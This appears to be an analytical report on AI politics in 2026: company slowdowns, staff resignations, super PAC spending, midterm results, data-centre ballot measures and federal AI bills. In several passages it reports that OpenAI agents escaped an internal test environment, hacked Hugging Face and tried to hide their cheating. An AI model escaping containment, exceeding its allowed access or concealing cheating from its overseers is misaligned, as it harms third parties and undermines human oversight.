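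The hack best explains why OpenAI slowed down in August, three weeks before Coxon resigned. The company's measures addressed what had gone wrong, with stricter isolation for test environments and much more monitoring. OpenAI also cited early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Employees had published their letter by then, but they hadn't asked OpenAI for any of these steps.

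Comparing the companies also suggests that staff pressure was not the main cause of the slowdown. Anthropic had about three times OpenAI's share of signatories, but OpenAI, the company that had lost control of its agents, slowed down first. This is a rough test because it covers only two companies, and Anthropic's staff may have seen less need to push managers who had signed the same letter.

The case that staff pressure had an effect is stronger for September. Amodei published his essay more than seven weeks after the hack became public, but only four days after Coxon resigned. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team, published his own criticism of the industry the day before the essay. Coxon's resignation and Benton's criticism would have made it hard for Amodei to say nothing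 that week.

But he had probably made up his mind earlier. A 3,800-word essay with a plan to let outsiders into the company probably took more than four days to prepare, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. METR's investigation, which revealed how serious the hack had been, had come out only in late August. Coxon's resignation therefore more likely affected when and how publicly the executives spoke than what they believed. A dated draft of the essay would settle much of this.

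Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, even though thezvi had noticed that employees of Musk's company were conspicuously missing from the July letter. So an executive may call for a slowdown without much visible pressure from staff, at least when doing so requires no sacrifice.

Sceptics suspect the executives acted mainly to benefit their businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might reassure investors. AI Central argues that the companies want rules they already follow because smaller competitors would have to build safety teams from scratch. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has made the same accusation.

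This doesn't explain the timing very well, because large companies had just as much reason to burden small ones in 2025. However, Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic had since pulled well ahead of other developers, including Chinese ones, which made a slowdown less risky for them. But Amodei also wants Congress to let states pass stricter laws and to keep AI companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Both would expose Anthropic to extra costs, and a company interested only in keeping competitors out would have little reason to ask for them.

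Commercial interest better explains why the slowdown was so limited. Anthropic released one new model ten days after Amodei's first essay and others ten days before it sold shares. It postponed a training run that customers would not have noticed for months. OpenAI's delay to Astra was also short, since by 9 October the company was citing a published safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

### Leaving or staying

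OpenAI's staff once forced the company to reverse a major decision. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They succeeded within days. A company can easily ignore 3% of its staff, but it can't function if nearly all of them leave. Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution, though, and in this case it defeated a board that had lost trust in Altman.

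Several of the people most worried about safety appear not to have signed that letter, and many of them soon left OpenAI. By May 2024, eight employees known for such concerns had left, two of them reportedly fired for leaking information. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team. In 2025, the head of the group preparing for catastrophic risks stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare team (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

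Those departures drew attention, but they didn't visibly slow OpenAI. They also left fewer people inside to object. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may mainly lose a critic, rather than work that makes its models more capable. Some of those who left OpenAI, including Leike, joined Anthropic, which may have made Anthropic safer but also made it a stronger competitor.

Amodei sees that movement of talent as a way to improve the industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's success also encourages other companies to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can set a good example without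 leading. His argument therefore supports working at a careful company more than it supports helping that company to lead.

Those who stay usually argue that someone less careful would replace them. Benton described safety researchers as trapped, because they can either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post applied similar reasoning to a whole company. If AI had an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic developed it first, but only 60% when a rival did, the commenter argued, then Anthropic stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

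The numbers are illustrative, and the argument leaves out how stopping might affect everyone else. If a general slowdown would raise the odds of a good outcome to 95%, stopping would be the better choice for Anthropic once it had more than about a 57% chance of causing that slowdown. That is a high chance to expect from one company's example. A bigger problem is that each company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none stops.

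One employee's resignation will hardly change which company wins, so it matters mainly for what other people learn from it. Coxon reached a huge audience, partly because he spoke soon after a frightening incident and because colleagues who kept their jobs publicly confirmed his account. A resignation at a quieter time, with nobody inside willing to support it, would probably achieve much less.

Mishkin advised people who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". That could include speaking out, as Hubinger and Steele did in September. OpenAI's dismissals in October, whatever the real reason for them, made speaking out there look riskier. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

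Benton chose a middle course and left Anthropic to work on independent evaluations of AI companies (Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Evaluators can criticise a company without its approval, but they need its cooperation to find out what is happening inside it. thezvi reports that companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Until they do, evaluators will depend heavily on employees who know what to look for and are willing to talk to them.

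## Elections, bills and local votes in 2026

In the United States, protesters, lobbyists, AI company staff and wealthy donors tried to influence the same elections and bills in 2026. In November, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress and restricted data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. By early December, none of the main federal bills on frontier AI had become law.

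### Money from both sides of the industry

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The best-known one in AI is Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who favoured regulation.

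Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First Action to oppose it. The group supports stricter rules, but half of the $80 million it raised came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

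| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Amount spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Federal records give lower totals. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million spent by the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that favour regulation. Those records cover spending for or against particular candidates, so the difference from the higher totals probably went on spending such as general advertising about AI. On either count, supporters of regulation spent more. Elon Musk spent at least $445 million, mostly on Republicans, which is far more than both sides together.

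Leading the Future's better win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. When Leading the Future took risks, it usually lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

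Winning candidates did not always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

### Alex Bores's defeat

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House of Representatives. Bores lost in June, although his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. The result is therefore poor evidence that Leading the Future's money beat him, and better evidence that pro-regulation money wasn't enough for him to win.

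The attacks may even have helped Bores at first. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin supports AI regulation, and little-known candidates often poll low at first. But an $8 million campaign against a state legislator may plausibly have made him famous, much as hostile coverage made Just Stop Oil famous.

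The defeat also weakened donors' support for Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in mid-October. Brockman's reversal is the clearest case in 2026 of staff pressure changing what the industry spent on politics. But staff pressure may not have been the only reason, because Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates the decision to September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, when publicly fighting AI regulation had become more embarrassing.

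### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both candidates.

Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, points to polls that asked people to choose between issues. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of voters said AI and data centres mattered most in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of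 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The second question is more useful for estimating how many votes AI moved. If 1% of voters had chosen a candidate based on AI alone and had split 60–40 in favour of regulation, a candidate who supported it would have gained a net 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

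The low ranking may understate AI's influence, since many voters who named the cost of living were probably thinking partly of their electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres. Candidates also campaigned on the subject. According to a summary of a Politico investigation by Ynet, an Israeli news site, Democrats ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres in this election cycle, after running none between 2020 and 2024. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points.

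However, Democrats won almost everywhere, including in places where data centres were not an issue. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Comparing Brown's result with those of Ohio Democrats who did not mention data centres would show more about the issue's effect on votes than his victory does.

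Two groups hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had the most impressive record of the election, as all 11 candidates they targeted lost. But this record has the same problem. Republicans were losing in South Carolina that year, so a group could have built up much of it just by picking vulnerable Republicans. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But one race is too few to show that the money made the difference.

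Ynet attributes the pro-regulation side's success to talking about jobs, children's safety and data centres instead of extinction, helped by public alarm over the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. This fits the message tests by the Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab. Because of this focus, many new members of Congress have promised to act on electricity bills, but far fewer have promised to stop superintelligence.

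### Why local campaigns against data centres won

Local campaigners against data centres did much better than campaigners for a pause. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) cites a count by Rosebud Consulting, in which 44 ballot measures restricting data centres passed in November and one community voted the other way. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites the election website Ballotpedia, which found that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. The totals differ because trackers define a data-centre measure differently, but they agree that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people.

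The drawbacks of a data centre are easy to understand. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). Residents could also see the land a company wanted to build on and ask how much water the data centre would use. A campaigner for a pause, by contrast, has to persuade people to worry about a machine that does not exist yet, built by a company they may never have dealt with.

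Opponents of data centres could also take their request to local decision-makers. A town council can refuse a building permit, and in many places residents could overrule the council. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. A town can also act alone, because rejecting a data centre keeps its pollution out of the town's air even if it is built in another state, whereas an AI pause needs other companies and countries to stop too.

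The ballot also let voters decide on data centres separately from other issues. In an election for Congress, someone who dislikes data centres may still vote for a candidate who supports them, because that candidate has a better plan for the economy. On a ballot measure, the same person can vote against data centres without giving up anything else. A measure can therefore win easily even when few voters rank its issue first.

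This makes the comparison with pause campaigns a little unfair, because American voters have never had a yes-or-no vote on a pause. The polls suggest a pause might do well if the wording were favourable.

The near-perfect record also comes from places where opponents were already organised. Nearly half of the successful measures were in Ohio, where outright bans received 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard. But an Ohio Northern University poll found that only 55% of adults across the state opposed data centres in their communities. Support for limits would probably be lower in a statewide vote, though a national survey by Heatmap found 75% opposed to local data centres (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)).

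The industry's spending did not prevent its defeat. Mother Jones cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the industry, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to one. Even a much smaller ratio would suggest that advertising couldn't overcome worries about electricity bills.

### Why these limits are not a pause

A local limit only stops companies from building certain data centres in one place. They can still build in the next county or abroad, and keep training new models in the data centres they already have. A pause would not need to stop construction, because companies could use new data centres to run existing models.

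Many of the measures are also narrower than the headlines implied. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that several last only a limited time, such as 180 days, or apply only to projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have approval. A much stricter Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. A company could still comply by using less water.

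So far, such limits have had little effect on total computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring online by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt cap.

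State governments could do more. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria on construction could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, had called for an immediate moratorium. If several large states stopped construction for a year or two, a shortage of computing power might slow frontier AI noticeably. The shortage would also make existing data centres more valuable, which would help the companies that own them or have long contracts to use them.

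Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect opposition to data centres with the campaign to slow AI development. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites the 2023 open letter and later remarks by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei about slowing down. The bill gives residents of an Ohio town and a researcher who fears extinction a common demand, though the residents might drop it if a company offered to pay for its own power plant.

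### A ban and two narrower bills

Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the 3rd and unveiled the bill on the 23rd. Two narrower bills had been before the House since July. The FRONTIER Act would set safety rules for the largest developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to turn off their systems.

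The table describes the two House bills as their sponsors introduced them. It draws on Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*; WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026); and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
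|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Main rule | No superintelligence, and no advanced AI development until a new department has written safety rules | Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits | Companies must be able to shut their systems down |
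| When the government could halt work | Immediately | When there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | After a serious incident |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; closure of the company | Civil or criminal penalties | Up to $20 million a day |

A strict regulator could decide that the ban covers some existing models, although Casar said that nobody would take away people's ChatGPT. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had already tried to hide their cheating (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

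The bill would also pause American development before any treaty exists, although it tells the government to seek one. On this point it is more radical than PauseAI, whose leaders say they would never support a unilateral pause. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

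The Hugging Face hack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, but the act might not cover a similar hack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and used an unreleased model.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about state laws. The bill began as part of a 269-page draft in June that would have barred states for at least three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI quickly rejected that draft (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would still have blocked new state requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency about risks.

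This created unusual alliances. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed one of the bill's co-sponsors, while Public First opposes federal limits on state laws if those limits lack adequate safeguards. So the moderate bill may have appealed to the industry partly because it offered protection from stricter state laws.

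### Did the ban help the narrower bills?

These bills are a rare chance to test the radical flank effect among proposals rather than groups. If the effect was positive, the ban should have made audits and shutdown powers look modest, and made legislators or companies more willing to accept them. Evidence might include sponsors' statements, new co-sponsors or changes to the bills.

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar can't have prompted the two narrower bills, which date from 23 July, six weeks before the ban was announced. Sanders had already proposed the data-centre moratorium in March, but the sponsors of the narrower bills gave a different reason for acting. On 6 August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).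 In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills. They too cited agents escaping from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Co-sponsor numbers don't show an effect either. The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors when Obernolte introduced it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and WLRN still listed five on 16 September. This is a weak test because the ban had been public for less than two weeks by then, and its sponsors had not yet unveiled the bill. Congress records the date each co-sponsor joins, so anyone could check whether support for either bill rose in the weeks after 23 September.

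OpenAI's support for independent audits is the best candidate for a positive effect of the proposed ban. On 15 September, twelve days after the ban's announcement, the company backed the audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time it had supported such a federal requirement. The possible ban gave OpenAI an obvious reason to support audits, but Coxon's resignation a week earlier or Amodei's call for slower development, published three days earlier, could also explain the decision. OpenAI had also supported some state AI laws before anyone proposed a ban, so it may have backed the audits anyway.

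One moderate group, the Alliance for Secure AI, contrasted its position with the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the group, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act, then said "a more measured approach" was necessary. This is roughly the strategy that the Austrian experiment on distancing supports. His response shows that a moderate advocate saw an opportunity, but not that any legislator responded.

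Later changes to the FRONTIER Act are harder to interpret. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. Politico reported that it would also add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban that practice, so the moderate bill had come to cover one of the same subjects with milder rules.

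The election explains this change at least as well. Democrats were about to take control of the House and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. AI companies had also been warning about recursive self-improvement for months. The change made the bill harder for its main Republican sponsor, Obernolte, to support, and he had not agreed to the new version by the end of November. The moderate proposal became more demanding and risked losing its bipartisan support, rather than becoming easier to accept beside the ban.

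There is no clear sign that the ban hurt the narrower bills either. Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, later became co-chair of a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members. He would have had good reason to avoid that role if the ban had made AI safety look like a left-wing cause.

There is no good evidence that the ban made the narrower bills easier to pass, and the Hugging Face hack better explains most of the interest in them. Some of their support also didn't depend on a contrast with the ban. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An account from a legislator who rejected audits in August but accepted them in October as preferable to the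 ban would change this assessment.

### The veto and the filibuster

President Trump is the biggest obstacle to all three bills. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he has refused to consider a pause. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every member voted, and all the Democrats voted to override, they would still need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

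Even a bill that Trump was willing to sign would have to get past the Senate filibuster, which means that most legislation needs 60 votes. Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, this favours proposals with sponsors from both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Legislators would have this reason to prefer those bills even if nobody had proposed a ban.

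The filibuster also lets Leading the Future lose most of its difficult races and still get much of what it wants. Its supporters benefit from delay, and it takes only 41 senators to block a bill. After the election, the group's spokesman reminded advocates of regulation that they could not pass anything without 60 votes.

Democrats may not vote together either. They disagree about whether AI companies should need licences, whom the courts should hold liable for harm, and how to tax data centres. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect these divisions to grow because the party won with many different kinds of candidate (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special committee on AI, which would take over part of their work.

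Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrived in January. Republicans still controlled both houses in December, and the bill had not left the Homeland Security Committee. Supporters of AI rules can also try to attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence budget. Members of both parties were trying to do this in late November with limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Republican speaker of the House, who had said in September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, supported them.
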